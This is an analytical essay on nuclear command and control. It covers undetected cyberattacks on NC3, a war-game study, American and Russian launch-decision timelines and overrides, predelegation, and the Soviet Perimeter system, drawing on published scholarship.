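Gartzke and Lindsay are more worried about cyberattacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) that the victim doesn't detect than about those it does. Most discussion of cyberattacks on NC3 assumes that the victim detects the attack and feels pressure to launch its missiles before it loses control of them.

Their argument starts from a difference between nuclear and cyber weapons. A country can display its nuclear missiles without making them much less useful, because knowing about a missile does not enable an enemy to stop it. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square for this reason. A cyber weapon loses its value when the target learns how it works. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but within weeks of its discovery engineers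 had patched the flaws it used. An attacker who has secretly disabled an enemy's NC3 therefore cannot threaten the enemy with this, and the enemy goes on bargaining as if its missiles worked.

In a crisis, each side may try to make the other back down by raising the risk of war, a tactic called brinkmanship. Let *G* be what a government gains if its opponent backs down, *L* what it loses if neither side does and war follows, and *q* the chance that the opponent backs down. If giving way counts as zero, standing firm makes sense only when *qG* > (1 − *q*)*L*, or

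*q* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If war would be 99 times as bad as winning the dispute would be good, the government can justify risking war only if it is more than 99 per cent sure that its opponent will back down. A government that trusts its missiles might well be that sure. But an opponent that has secretly disabled them has much less reason to back down, so the probability that it will (*q*) is far lower than the government believes.

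Gartzke and Lindsay set out what they expect in a crisis, depending on whether an intrusion is real and what the target knows:

| What the target detects | No real intrusion | Real intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stable deterrence | High risk of war |
| An intrusion that it cannot fix | The other side can bluff | The other side can coerce it |
| An intrusion that it believes it has fixed | Growing hostility | Growing hostility |

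A country that detects an intrusion into its command systems might launch early for fear of losing its weapons. It also can't be sure of the intruder's motive, because spying on a network and preparing to disable it involve many of the same methods.

Governments know in general that such attacks are possible. American officials talk openly about stopping missiles "left of launch", meaning before they take off, and The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* includes cyberattacks among the means. Russia and China have jointly criticised the idea. On the figures above, a government should give way if it sees even a 2 per cent chance that its opponent has disabled its missiles and will stand firm. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that such fears may make states more careful, but they expect most victims to underestimate how vulnerable they are.

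Secrecy can also confuse the attacker's own side. Lindsay points out in *Digital Strangelove* that the strict classification of cyber options and nuclear war plans makes it harder for officials to coordinate. Diplomats could be negotiating without knowing why their own leaders were so confident.

### What players did with a cyber weapon

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a war game to see how people would behave if they had such a weapon or faced one. The 580 players formed 115 teams and mostly played in person, at universities, military colleges and other institutions in several countries. About 71 per cent of the players were American, and 16 per cent said they had nuclear expertise. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour.

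The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups. The first group had an "exploit", a cyber weapon that would probably prevent the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown time. The second learned that they were vulnerable to the same weapon, held by the neighbour. The third had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and the fourth had neither. The researchers deliberately made the exploit a worst case, and they consider one that powerful unlikely unless a state has a highly centralised NC3 system with few backups.

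In the first scenario, the neighbour seized a border region, and no team used nuclear weapons. In the second, it invaded and prepared its nuclear forces:

| Group | Share that used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|
| Exploit only | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 0% |
| Neither | 0% |

If the groups were roughly equal in size, these percentages represent about six teams in one exploit group and three in the other. All nine would fall in the two exploit groups by chance less than one time in 500, so the exploit probably mattered. The difference between six and three could easily be due to chance.

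The exploit seems to have made players bolder. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of the teams with only the exploit used it, as did 92 per cent of those with both. More than 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans. Forty-three teams described plans to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of those teams included a cyberattack on the neighbour's NC3.

Knowing about a vulnerability mostly made players more cautious. Among players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60 per cent said after the first scenario that it had encouraged nuclear restraint, and 48 per cent said so after the second. No team's written plan gave fear of the vulnerability as a reason to use nuclear weapons. This is evidence against the common prediction that a state worried about its NC3 will rush to strike first.

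Some vulnerable teams instead planned to automate retaliation or to predelegate it, which means giving someone below the national leader advance authority to use nuclear weapons. One team told lower-level commanders to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3. Under that order, an intrusion, or a fault that resembled one, could have led those commanders to start a nuclear war when no one had fired a missile.

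The games test only part of Gartzke and Lindsay's argument. They support the claim that a side with a secret advantage is tempted to take risks. But the vulnerable teams knew they were vulnerable, so their caution shows little about how a government unaware of its vulnerability would act. Also, no opposing team responded to the players' moves, and hardly any of the players would have had to make such a decision in real life.

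### Why an attacker could not count on success

Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, sees NC3's growing use of digital technology as a pressing security concern. But according to the Munk School's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear War*, he thinks the difficulty of getting remote access to NC3 and secretly controlling it "cannot be overstated".

Old equipment is one obstacle to intrusion. According to HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*, officials at the American warhead agency said that current weapons contain little information technology at risk because they are old. Newer weapons, due after 2030, may contain more. NC3 is also losing some of this protection. Schneider and colleagues report that the United States has committed more than $77 billion to replacing older NC3 systems with digital ones. However, Gartzke and Lindsay count outdated infrastructure among the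 sources of NC3's weakness.

Several parallel links and many kinds of sensor are a better defence, because an attacker may have to break into each one separately. Schneider thinks a cyberattack on any one sensor would now do far less damage than when warning depended on a few satellites. However, modern sensors send their data to a small number of processing centres, which have become more valuable targets than the sensors. A centre may also serve forces fighting a conventional war. An enemy might attack it for that reason alone, and its owner could mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack.

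An attacker also cannot rehearse on the enemy's real network, and a change to the software or wiring could defeat months of preparation. A leader who counted on a cyberattack when trying to destroy another country's missiles would risk losing cities if it failed. That risk should discourage an attack, but only if leaders take the uncertainty seriously. Schneider and colleagues described the exploit and the vulnerability to their players in almost the same uncertain terms, but players still tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability.

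The balance also depends on which states are involved. Gartzke and Lindsay expect the United States and Russia to be hard targets for each other. They worry most about a crisis between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, where the stronger side could probably break into the weaker side's systems and the weaker side might never know. Even then, they think cyberattacks add only slightly to a very small risk of nuclear war.

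AI could help intruders deceive the people who run these systems. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 specialists for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation. In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, they warn that keeping a human in the loop may not be enough if AI can corrupt the information that person relies on. They also describe how an adversary could use commercial data to identify nuclear personnel and send them tailored threats or false messages through personal phones and accounts, where their employers would not see them.

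AI that finds and exploits software flaws would make another part of an intruder's work easier. It would help less with reaching an isolated network or proving beforehand that an attack would disable every link. Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws first, but must then repair them. One programme in GAO's review had fixed only one of the 20 flaws identified in an earlier assessment, and the next test team used the others to take control.

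## What leaders can decide, stop or reverse in the minutes available

Even when a warning is true and nobody has tampered with it, a president has only the minutes that sensors, officers and launch crews don't need. That time depends on where the missiles came from and what the president is trying to save.

### Thirty minutes from Russia

The most detailed public timeline comes from Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer and critic of launch on warning, assumed a Russian attack with ICBMs alone:

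| Step | Minutes taken | Minutes since Russian launch |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the missiles | 1 | 1 |
| Warning teams report how confident they are | 3 | 4 |
| Officers reach the president and any available advisers | 5 | 9 |
| An officer briefs the president | 1 | 10 |
| The president decides | 7 | 17 |
| The president gives the order and proves their identity | 1 | 18 |
| The Pentagon writes and sends the launch order | 2 | 20 |
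| Crews check it, unlock the missiles and turn their keys | 2 | 22 |
| The silo missiles leave one after another | 5 | 27 |

Russian warheads begin to land between minutes 27 and 30. Everything except the president's decision takes 20 minutes, which leaves seven minutes for that decision if the first warhead lands at minute 27. Blair puts it at "roughly six minutes".

Ground radars detect the missiles only between minutes 10 and 15, so the president starts deliberating with only infrared data. If radar confirms the warning at minute 15, the president has two minutes left to act on a warning that satisfies dual phenomenology.

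Only the silo missiles require such a fast decision. On the same timeline, American submarines start firing between minutes 35 and 40, and bombers take at least eight hours to reach their firing points. Sending either force an order at minute 17 has no advantage, as long as someone can still send one later.

About a dozen senior people may join the call, but some have failed to join in time, both in exercises and in real events. Those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), which gives an earlier version of the timeline, has the four-star head of Strategic Command brief the president and make a recommendation. The 2020 version gives that job to a one-star general or a colonel on duty at the Pentagon.

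### Why published estimates differ

| Estimate | Time for the president to decide |
|---|---|
| Brzezinski in the Carter years, according to Gates | 3 to 7 minutes |
| President Reagan | 6 minutes |
| Blair in 2017 | At most 10 minutes |
| NTI | At most 12 minutes |
| Marsh in 1985 | 14 to 18 minutes |

The first figure appears in the National Security Archive's account of the 3 a.m. phone call. The Japan Times (2017) reported Blair's earlier figure.

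Much of the disagreement is about when the president's decision time starts and stops. Marsh starts it as soon as NORAD's commander has reported his confidence, and allows six minutes for sending and carrying out the order. Blair adds six minutes for finding and briefing the president, and allows ten from the president's decision until the last silo missile leaves. A 1975 RAND report, published by the National Security Archive, estimates that missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a decision. Either using that figure or assuming that the first warhead lands at minute 30 would alone increase the president's time in Blair's timeline from seven minutes to ten.

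### Twelve minutes from a submarine

A missile from a submarine off the American coast might arrive in 10 to 15 minutes. If the flight took 12 minutes, the briefing in Blair's timeline would end at minute 10, two minutes before impact. The launch order takes about five minutes to give, send and carry out, so the first warhead would land before the crews turned their keys, even if the president decided instantly.

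Officers could save some time by cutting the briefing or finding the president sooner. If they did both in one minute instead of six, the president would have about two minutes to decide, and only the first silo missiles would launch in time. Silos far inland would be hit slightly later than Washington, but the person who must give the order might not have that extra time. Blair concludes that such an attack could rule out launch on warning, and that stealthy cruise missiles might give no warning.

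Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, also consider an attack on the leadership the most worrying case for decision time. Their study, which Congress required the Pentagon to commission, treats the extra minutes from better sensors mainly as time for the president to escape. A president who expects to survive, or who trusts a successor to take over, has less reason to launch at once.

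### Who can stop a launch

On Blair's timings for an ICBM attack, the American overrides end at these points:

| Who | What they can do | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders of NORAD and Strategic Command | Judge the warning false or too weak | When the president joins the call, by minute 9 |
| President | Refuse, wait, or choose a smaller strike | When the crews turn their keys, by minute 22 |
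| Pentagon duty officers | Refuse an order that is unlawful or that they cannot authenticate | When they send the order, by minute 20 |
| Launch crews | Withhold a vote, or cancel another centre's lone vote | When two centres have voted |
| Bomber crews | Turn back if ordered | When they release their weapons, hours later |

Commanders' judgement has been the main safeguard against false warnings so far. According to Chambers and colleagues, officers correctly identified every past false warning before it led to a presidential decision on nuclear use. But the protocol gives warning crews only three minutes to assess an alarm. Blair writes that crews took eight minutes in the two most frightening alarms, and that their superiors immediately fired them. If so, the Air Force punished the kind of caution that this override depends on. Missiles that change direction in flight have since made the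 judgement harder. Blair says that officers notified Presidents George W. Bush and Obama of ambiguous launches as they happened, which never occurred during the Cold War.

No launch can properly go ahead without an order, so a president can refuse by doing nothing. Taking back an order is harder. Cortino and Murphy list "terminating" a nuclear operation among the command system's functions, but a counter-order has to reach the crews before they turn their keys. If the counter-order takes one minute to give and two to send, a president who ordered a launch at minute 17 must decide to cancel it by minute 19.

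The US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. The defence secretary has no formal role in approving it, and the officer who checks the president's code only confirms the president's identity. In the last months of Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger improvised a check of doubtful legal standing. He told the Pentagon that if an unexpected nuclear order came, it should check with him or Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, before acting on it.

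Officers must refuse a plainly unlawful order. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, said in November 2017 that he would tell the president if an order was illegal and then offer lawful alternatives. But the Pentagon sends the launch order straight to the crews, and Strategic Command may receive it only when the crews do. Military lawyers also review the prepared options in advance, so an officer would probably presume that any of them was lawful. Underground crews know even less, since the message specifies the plan but not the reason for it.

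Torges (2026) observes in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that leaders readily accept safeguards against forged orders, which protect their control, but tend to resist checks on whether a genuine order is sound, because those checks constrain them. The American system fits this pattern.

### Two people, two votes

Under the two-person rule, any act that could release a nuclear weapon requires at least two authorised people, each able to recognise a wrong step by the other. In a Minuteman launch centre, the key switches are too far apart for one officer to turn both. The rule does not apply to the president, who can order a launch alone.

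Votes from two of a squadron's five centres launch its missiles immediately, so another centre cannot block the launch. A single vote only starts a timer, and any other centre in the squadron can cancel the vote with an inhibit command before the timer runs out. If none does, the missiles launch. This allows one surviving centre to carry out an order after an attack has destroyed the rest.

Suppose each crew refuses a genuine order with probability *r*, independently of the others. The squadron fails to launch only if at least four crews refuse and one of them cancels any remaining vote. The chance of four or more refusals is

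5*r*⁴(1 − *r*) + *r*⁵

If each crew has a 20 per cent chance of refusing (*r*), refusals block the squadron's launch 0.7 per cent of the time. Even if *r* is 50 per cent, the squadron still launches about 81 per cent of the time. As its designers intended, the arrangement is good at stopping one rogue crew and at carrying out a presidential order despite a few refusals. It is a weak defence against a bad presidential order. The formula understates the crews' power to block a launch if they might all refuse for the same reason, but their shared training and the same brief message could also lead them all to obey.

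The launch codes are another limit on the president's control. Blair points out that the president's card only proves identity, and that the military has always held the codes that make a launch order valid. A crew that receives a correctly coded message cannot tell whether the president approved it.

Every override on a missile ends at launch. Bombers are the only part of the force that leaves a president hours to reconsider.

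### Russia's Kazbek and the Cheget

Russian leaders authorise nuclear use through Kazbek, a communications system built in the late Soviet period. The Cheget is its portable terminal, the briefcase that Yeltsin activated in 1995. An officer carries one near the president at all times. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, Russia's military high command, have terminals too.

In peacetime, Russia's command network is set up so that it cannot carry a launch order. If warning officers judge an attack to be real, they alert the holders of the three terminals, who can then confer. A preliminary command prepares the network to carry an order. The president uses the Cheget, a briefcase terminal that cannot itself launch missiles, to send permission to the General Staff, which adds the necessary codes and sends the order to the forces.

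The warning officers therefore have the first chance to override the system, as Petrov did in 1983. The president can withhold permission, and the General Staff could decline to pass it on. Accounts differ on whether the other two terminal holders have a veto or only advise. Launch crews have less power to stop a launch than their American counterparts, because the General Staff can reportedly send launch commands directly to missiles in their silos. As in the United States, nobody can recall a missile after launch. A separate Soviet system, Perimeter, was designed to pass on launch authority if leaders fell silent.

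No public Russian timeline is as detailed as Blair's, but a Russian commander who depended on radar alone would have about 15 minutes' notice. The American steps after detection take 19 minutes even without any time for the president to think, so a Russian launch on warning would have to be much faster. Bypassing the crews would save a few minutes but would remove one human override.

### Losing control while people still act

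Leaders can lose much of their control even when no step is automated, because some steps begin before they know about them. In November 1979, fighters and the president's airborne command post took off during a false alarm that nobody had reported to the president. In October 1973, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, senior officials ordered American forces worldwide to their highest alert since the Cuban missile crisis while Nixon slept. In a launch centre in Montana, Blair and his crewmate took out their launch keys and codes and strapped themselves into their chairs. The officials were worried that Moscow might send troops, and the alert could be reversed. But Soviet forces were also on high alert, and if Nixon had woken to a crisis, the American alert would already have made it worse.

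The president chooses from prepared options. While an officer gives the one-minute briefing, the military aide shows the president cards with the basic details of each option. The president has no time to check the full plan, so the formal power to choose may not bring control over the result. Blair writes that a Cold War president who picked a major strike described as avoiding Soviet cities would have destroyed all the large ones, because planners had designed the targeting badly.

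Missile crews also practise far more than presidents. A missile officer typically carries out hundreds of mock launches, and Blair's crew could fire its missiles within one or two minutes of receiving an order. Presidents hardly practise at all, and New Politics reports that retired Lieutenant General Dan Karbler believes Reagan was the last to take part in an exercise. In an earlier exercise, according to a general who stood beside him, Carter answered a limited Soviet strike with an enormous one that would probably have provoked an all-out attack. People who play the president in exercises still complain that the procedure "jams" them into deciding too soon.

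### Authority given in advance

Predelegation moves the decision further from the president. President Eisenhower approved it in 1957, and instructions issued in 1959 allowed certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in response to an attack if there was no time to get a decision from the president or a successor. In January 1961, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy warned President Kennedy that a commander facing a major Soviet military action could start a nuclear war if he could not reach the White House. A communications failure would have been enough to cut the commander off, and later that year supposedly separate lines from Omaha all failed at once.

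Blair says that Kennedy left the instructions in place and that every other president from Eisenhower to Reagan issued some version of his own. In Blair's account, the instructions applied only if two conditions were both met: communications had failed or the leaders were incapacitated, and an identified enemy had carried out confirmed nuclear strikes. The second condition is an important safeguard because it meant that a communications failure alone was not enough. But the senior commanders passed their authority down, generally to two-star officers, including the one aboard Strategic Air Command's airborne command post. A former deputy head of the command told Blair that he could have ordered an all-out nuclear attack.

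The arrangement made launch on warning less necessary. A president who knows that someone else can retaliate has less reason to fire before being killed, and an enemy has less to gain from attacking the country's leadership. But an officer with a partial view of a war may choose a strike that the president would have refused.

According to Blair, President Clinton and his defence secretary, William Perry, ended predelegation in about 1993 but left the launch codes spread among military posts. Perry confirmed to Blair that predelegation had ended. Blair expects that a president who chose to wait for the explosions during an attack would almost certainly have to decide again whether to delegate launch authority.

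### A drill or a decision

Blair argues that launch on warning turns the president's decision into the last step of a drill. Officers read from checklists, planners have already written the options, and stopping to ask a question uses up scarce time. In his view this turns people into "virtual automatons". General Lee Butler, a former head of the American strategic forces, thought the military had never accepted riding out an attack and had built procedures that would "drive the president invariably" towards launching before the first warhead landed. Reagan, George W. Bush and Obama all objected to the time pressure. In his 2013 nuclear guidance, Obama told the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning but to keep it available.

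Chambers and colleagues, who are independent analysts, give the fullest version of the official reply. After 33 interviews with current and former officials and other experts, they wrote that a president "always has the option not to employ nuclear weapons". They reject the usual picture of warning leading quickly to launch, and say a president can go back and forth between assessing the attack and considering responses. In their account, only a huge strike that seemed likely to destroy most of the silo missiles would create strong pressure to fire them, and even then the submarines would survive.

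They are right about the president's authority, and their point about submarines is a good reason to use that authority. But a president would have to understand that point before the call, and they concede that most senior advisers have had very little exposure to the process. They also report that officers have made the scripts for these calls more conversational and "less interrogative", which suggests that earlier presidents would have faced calls closer to Blair's description.

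The study also defends the short deadline as a deterrent. If Moscow knows that a president has only minutes to consider using hundreds of weapons, it cannot count on a measured response. This does not strictly contradict the claim that the president is free to wait, because uncertainty may be enough to deter. But the deterrent works only to the extent that Russian leaders think haste could produce a launch, which is the outcome that worries Blair. In a critique published by the National Security Archive, an adviser to the Carter administration accepted that a president could decide that quickly but thought that policy should not force him to.

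### Johnson v. Weinberger

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, asking the courts to declare launch on warning unconstitutional. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility backed the suit. Johnson argued that a peacetime launch based on electronic signals would start a war that only Congress could declare, and that the president would be handing the powers of commander-in-chief to a computer.

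A federal district judge dismissed the case in 1984, ruling that it raised political questions courts were not competent to decide. At the appeal hearing in July 1985, the government's lawyer said the issue was whether judges should consider the policy at all, not whether it was wise. The appeals judges pressed Johnson's lawyer on whether launch on warning already existed. She replied that the equipment was in place and the rest depended on orders and procedures.

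The appeals court upheld the dismissal that November on different grounds (Los Angeles Times, *The State*, 1985). It found no evidence that the government had officially adopted a launch-on-warning policy, and federal courts cannot give advisory opinions. Neither court decided whether launch on warning was constitutional.

Johnson's claim about computers was too strong as a description of the American system, in which a president has to give the order and crews have to turn keys. It is harder to dismiss the narrower claim that a president with six minutes and no independent source of information may be able to do little more than accept the computers' output. Testing the narrower claim in court would have required evidence about secret government procedures. In the mid-1980s Weinberger confiscated a report Blair had written on the subject for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, and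 defied a congressional demand to return it.

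## Systems that pass on launch authority when leaders fall silent

Every override described so far depends on a leader who is alive and can reach the forces. A decapitation strike would kill the leader, cut communications, or both, so nuclear states have to decide beforehand what their forces should do if that happens. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass launch authority to a small crew in a deep bunker. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand.

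Soviet planners wanted such a system because their command links were poor. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995) includes testimony from Aleksei Kalashnikov, who spent decades testing missiles and had compared the two superpowers' command systems for the General Staff. He found that the United States had eight fully protected command centres and the Soviet Union had none, while a single military cable linked Moscow with the Far East. He calculated that after an all-out attack the country could launch only 2 per cent of its missiles. Two research institutes estimated 6 and 10 per cent. By any of these estimates, many missiles could have survived an attack but not been launched, because nobody could have sent them an order.

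### How Perimeter works

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes how Soviet planners designed a launch procedure in which leaders would normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before deciding whether to retaliate. In the late 1960s a Soviet commission chose to ride out an attack rather than launch on warning, partly because Soviet radars would have detected missiles too late. Until explosions occurred, leaders would normally respond to a serious warning by sending only the preliminary command, which makes the network physically able to carry a launch order.

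The preliminary command also gives a reserve command post permission to issue the launch order itself, under certain conditions. The post has to confirm nuclear explosions and establish that both the political leadership and the General Staff's central post are gone. Combined with other accounts, the sequence looks like this:

| Step | Machine or human |
|---|---|
| Senior leaders switch the system on in a crisis | Human |
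| Sensors check for the light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure of nuclear explosions | Machine |
| Equipment tests the links to the leaders and the General Staff | Machine |
| If the links are dead, authority passes to a small crew in a bunker | Machine, under the leaders' earlier permission |
| The crew launches command rockets | Human, though some accounts dispute this |
| The rockets broadcast launch orders as they fly over the country | Machine |
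| Surviving missiles launch | Machine |

Blair (1993) adds in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the General Staff's activating message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles. If so, a sensor fault could not start a war in peacetime, because the equipment would lack a complete order to send. The command rockets carry transmitters instead of warheads, and each can broadcast for about half an hour. They stand in silos or on mobile launchers up to 600 miles from the radio station that triggers them.

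According to Missilery.info, engineers set aside ten command rockets for flight tests and needed only seven. During the tests, ICBMs of three types took off after receiving launch orders relayed by a command rocket in flight. The Soviet military rehearsed the full launch sequence on 13 November 1984, when a command rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to the Kamchatka peninsula. Perimeter entered service in 1985.

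### How automatic it was

Blair's 1993 article in the New York Times introduced Perimeter to many American readers. He wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was "totally automated". Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel, replied in the same newspaper with an article headed *The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch*. West Hawaii Today (2012) reported that Yarynich's superiors had assigned him to perfect the system when it was in trouble, and that it was only "partially automatic". Yarynich later wrote *C3* (2003), a book on nuclear command that Podvig uses for much of his own description.

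Blair and Yarynich agreed that there were people in the bunker but disagreed about the role of those people. In Blair's first account, they operate equipment. Yarynich considered them a "last layer of sanity", a phrase that Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* takes from David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009).

Some of the confusion comes from using "automatic" both for carrying out a launch order and for deciding to give one. In 2003 Blair wrote that the command rockets could launch almost the entire Russian missile force "without human intervention". Podvig replied, in the comments on his post *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), that missiles could indeed leave their silos without any action by local crews. This is automatic only in the first sense, and Podvig insists that Perimeter never had an automatic response.

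Former Soviet officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the military had deployed an automatic launch trigger. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) presents interviews conducted by a Pentagon contractor. General Andrian Danilevich, a former adviser to the chief of the General Staff, said that the Soviets had explored automatic triggers, found them "too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped work. Several others said that the military had deployed an automatic trigger but would have switched it on only in a crisis. A retired colonel, Mikhail Timoshenko, later claimed in a Russian newspaper that the system assessed the situation and made decisions by itself.

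A document from the time supports Danilevich. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's military industry department, complained that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system". He probably would not have written this if the system that entered service that year had been fully automatic. Podvig concludes from such documents that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the command system never operated fully automatically. The documents cannot rule out a later change, but they are better evidence than recollections from the 1990s.

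Perimeter was therefore most probably a semi-automated system, with one human decision at the start and another in the bunker. How much choice the crew really had is unknown. According to Hoffman, a well-drilled crew "would naturally push the button" once the short checklist was complete. Yarynich thought they might refuse, since there would be little point in retaliating "if half the globe is already wiped out". Both views are guesses about how a few officers would behave in a situation that no one has experienced. If the bunker crew refused, Perimeter's rockets would stay on the ground, whereas in an American launch other crews can carry out an order that one crew refuses.

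### Whether it still works

Timoshenko wrote that Russia took Perimeter off combat duty in June 1995, but General Viktor Yesin, who led the main staff of the missile forces from 1994 to 1996, said in a 2018 interview that it was working and "even improved". Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* notes that he did not describe the sensors or say how anyone would switch the system on. Yesin held office at the time of the supposed shutdown, so he is the better witness on whether it happened. But in the same interview he warned the United States against putting missiles in Europe, which gave him a reason to make Russian retaliation sound reliable.

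Western specialists also disagreed about whether Russia had begun to shut down parts of the system. In ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009), Hoffman reported signs that it had, while Blair saw no reason to think so. President Putin said in November 2020 that Russia had almost finished a command post able to withstand a nuclear strike, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Announces Nuclear Attack-Proof Command Post* (2020). Such a post would make Perimeter less necessary, but the announcement does not show whether Russia still relies on Perimeter.

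Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, made the best-known recent reference to Dead Hand. On 31 July 2025, during a quarrel with President Trump over the war in Ukraine, he told Trump to remember how dangerous the "fabled" Dead Hand could be, as Osborn (2025) translated it for Reuters. NDTV's *After 'Dead Hand' Threat, Trump Moves Two Nuclear Submarines Near Russia* quotes him as calling it something "which doesn't even exist". He was probably being ironic, and either version works as a threat without confirming anything about the system.

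Trump replied the next day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "appropriate regions" (Axios, *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"*, 2025). The Kremlin's spokesman then urged caution about nuclear rhetoric and said that Putin's position was the definitive one (Meduza, *Kremlin spokesman says everyone should be extremely cautious with nuclear rhetoric*, 2025).

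### Deterring an attack on the leadership

An enemy has less to gain from killing a country's leaders if it knows that retaliation will follow anyway. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system could not have this effect on an enemy who had never heard of it. American intelligence tracked both missiles in the 1984 rehearsal, but Blair says they seemed to be an unremarkable test. Belyakov's proposal for an automatic system included notifying the adversary, presumably when tension rose, but his superiors did not pursue the proposal.

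Hoffman and others told ABC News that the Soviets kept Perimeter secret because they feared the United States would try to disable it. Soviet leaders chose to protect the system at the expense of most of its deterrent effect. Gartzke and Lindsay describe the same tradeoff with cyber weapons. Hoffman, however, says Perimeter was never meant as a deterrent.

Perimeter may deter better now that its existence is public. Yesin warned, however, that Russia would have "few means remaining" by the time the system operated, since it can launch only the missiles that survive. Even a few missiles might be enough to deter an attack. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which the military expected about 15 per cent of its mobile launchers to survive an attack and be able to destroy 80 targets in the United States.

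### Relieving the pressure to launch

Hoffman and Blair both say Perimeter was also meant to let ageing Soviet leaders delay a decision. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait, confident that someone would retaliate if the attack proved real. Hoffman imagines the leader thinking, "If it's a flock of geese, I won't make a mistake." Blair had worries about the system, but he told ABC News that this had made everyone safer.

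The rule given earlier for launching on a warning shows why this could work. A leader should launch early only if the probability of a real attack exceeds *W* / (*L* + *W*), where *L* is the loss from waiting through a real attack and *W* is the loss from launching by mistake. If the two losses are equal, a leader needs to be more than 50 per cent sure. If Perimeter preserves enough retaliation to cut *L* to a tenth of *W*, the leader needs to be more than 91 per cent sure, and a satellite report alone would rarely justify that.

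There is little historical evidence that leaders used Perimeter to relieve pressure to launch quickly. Petrov's alarm in 1983 came before the system entered service. Yeltsin waited during the Norwegian rocket alarm of January 1995, but no public account attributes this to Perimeter. Podvig's description also suggests that there was less pressure to relieve than Hoffman assumes, because leaders were already supposed to wait for explosions under Soviet procedure.

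Russian doctrine has since put more weight on launching quickly. The 2020 version already had a launch-on-warning clause, which Putin extended in 2024 to mass launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks these statements may be meant to keep an attacker guessing and that the underlying procedure has probably changed little. But if Perimeter had fully removed the time pressure on Russia's leaders, Russia would have had less reason to advertise launch on warning.

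Delay also has a drawback. Leaders may send the preliminary command fairly readily because it is not a launch order. Once they do, the network can transmit a launch order, which it could not do before, and a subordinate crew may gain the authority to give one.

### What explosions and silence can prove

None of the false alarms described in earlier sections would have met Perimeter's conditions. The moon, a sunlit cloud, a test tape and a broken chip all produced reports of missiles, but no nuclear weapon exploded. Requiring an explosion on one's own soil is a far stricter test than any sensor reading of missiles in flight. According to Podvig, Soviet designers of the command system aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid impact.

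The meteor that exploded near Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, in February 2013 shows why Perimeter would need several kinds of sensor. It was about 20 metres across and exploded with the energy of 400 to 500 kilotons of TNT, producing a brilliant flash, a blast wave that broke thousands of windows and a tremor that seismometers recorded. Perimeter's sensors reportedly check for all three of these signs and for nuclear radiation, and only the absence of radiation distinguished the meteor from a bomb.

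The timing of the signals would also help distinguish a real explosion from a computer fault. Light from an explosion 50 kilometres away arrives at once, the ground shock after about ten seconds, and the air blast after about two and a half minutes. A fault that triggered every sensor together would not match that pattern. Public accounts do not say whether Perimeter's equipment or crew would make this comparison.

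Sensors can confirm a nuclear explosion without showing who caused it. An accidental one near a Soviet command centre, of the kind the 1968 bomber crash might have caused at Thule, would have produced much the same readings on Perimeter's sensors as an attack meant to kill the leadership.

Silence is weaker evidence than explosions, because a broken link looks the same as a dead leadership, and some links fail without anyone noticing. Let *d* be the chance that the leaders are dead, and *f* the chance that every link has failed even though they are alive. If dead leaders always mean silence, the probability that silent leaders are dead is

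*d* / (*d* + (1 − *d*)*f*)

Suppose nuclear explosions have created a 20 per cent chance that the leaders are dead. If their communication links fail by accident only once in 1,000 times, silence raises that chance to 99.6 per cent. But explosions also cut cables, burn out electronics and disrupt radio. If this damage gives living leaders a 50 per cent chance of not getting through, silence raises the chance that they are dead only to 33 per cent. Perimeter's two tests are therefore not independent, because the explosions that confirm an attack also make silence a less reliable sign that the leaders have died.

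A crew cut off in a bunker could try other command posts, listen for civilian and foreign radio stations, and compare readings from sensors at different sites. The crew would have a strong reason to wait if Moscow's ordinary broadcasts continued, but if the broadcasts had stopped, they could conclude only that something had happened to the transmitters.

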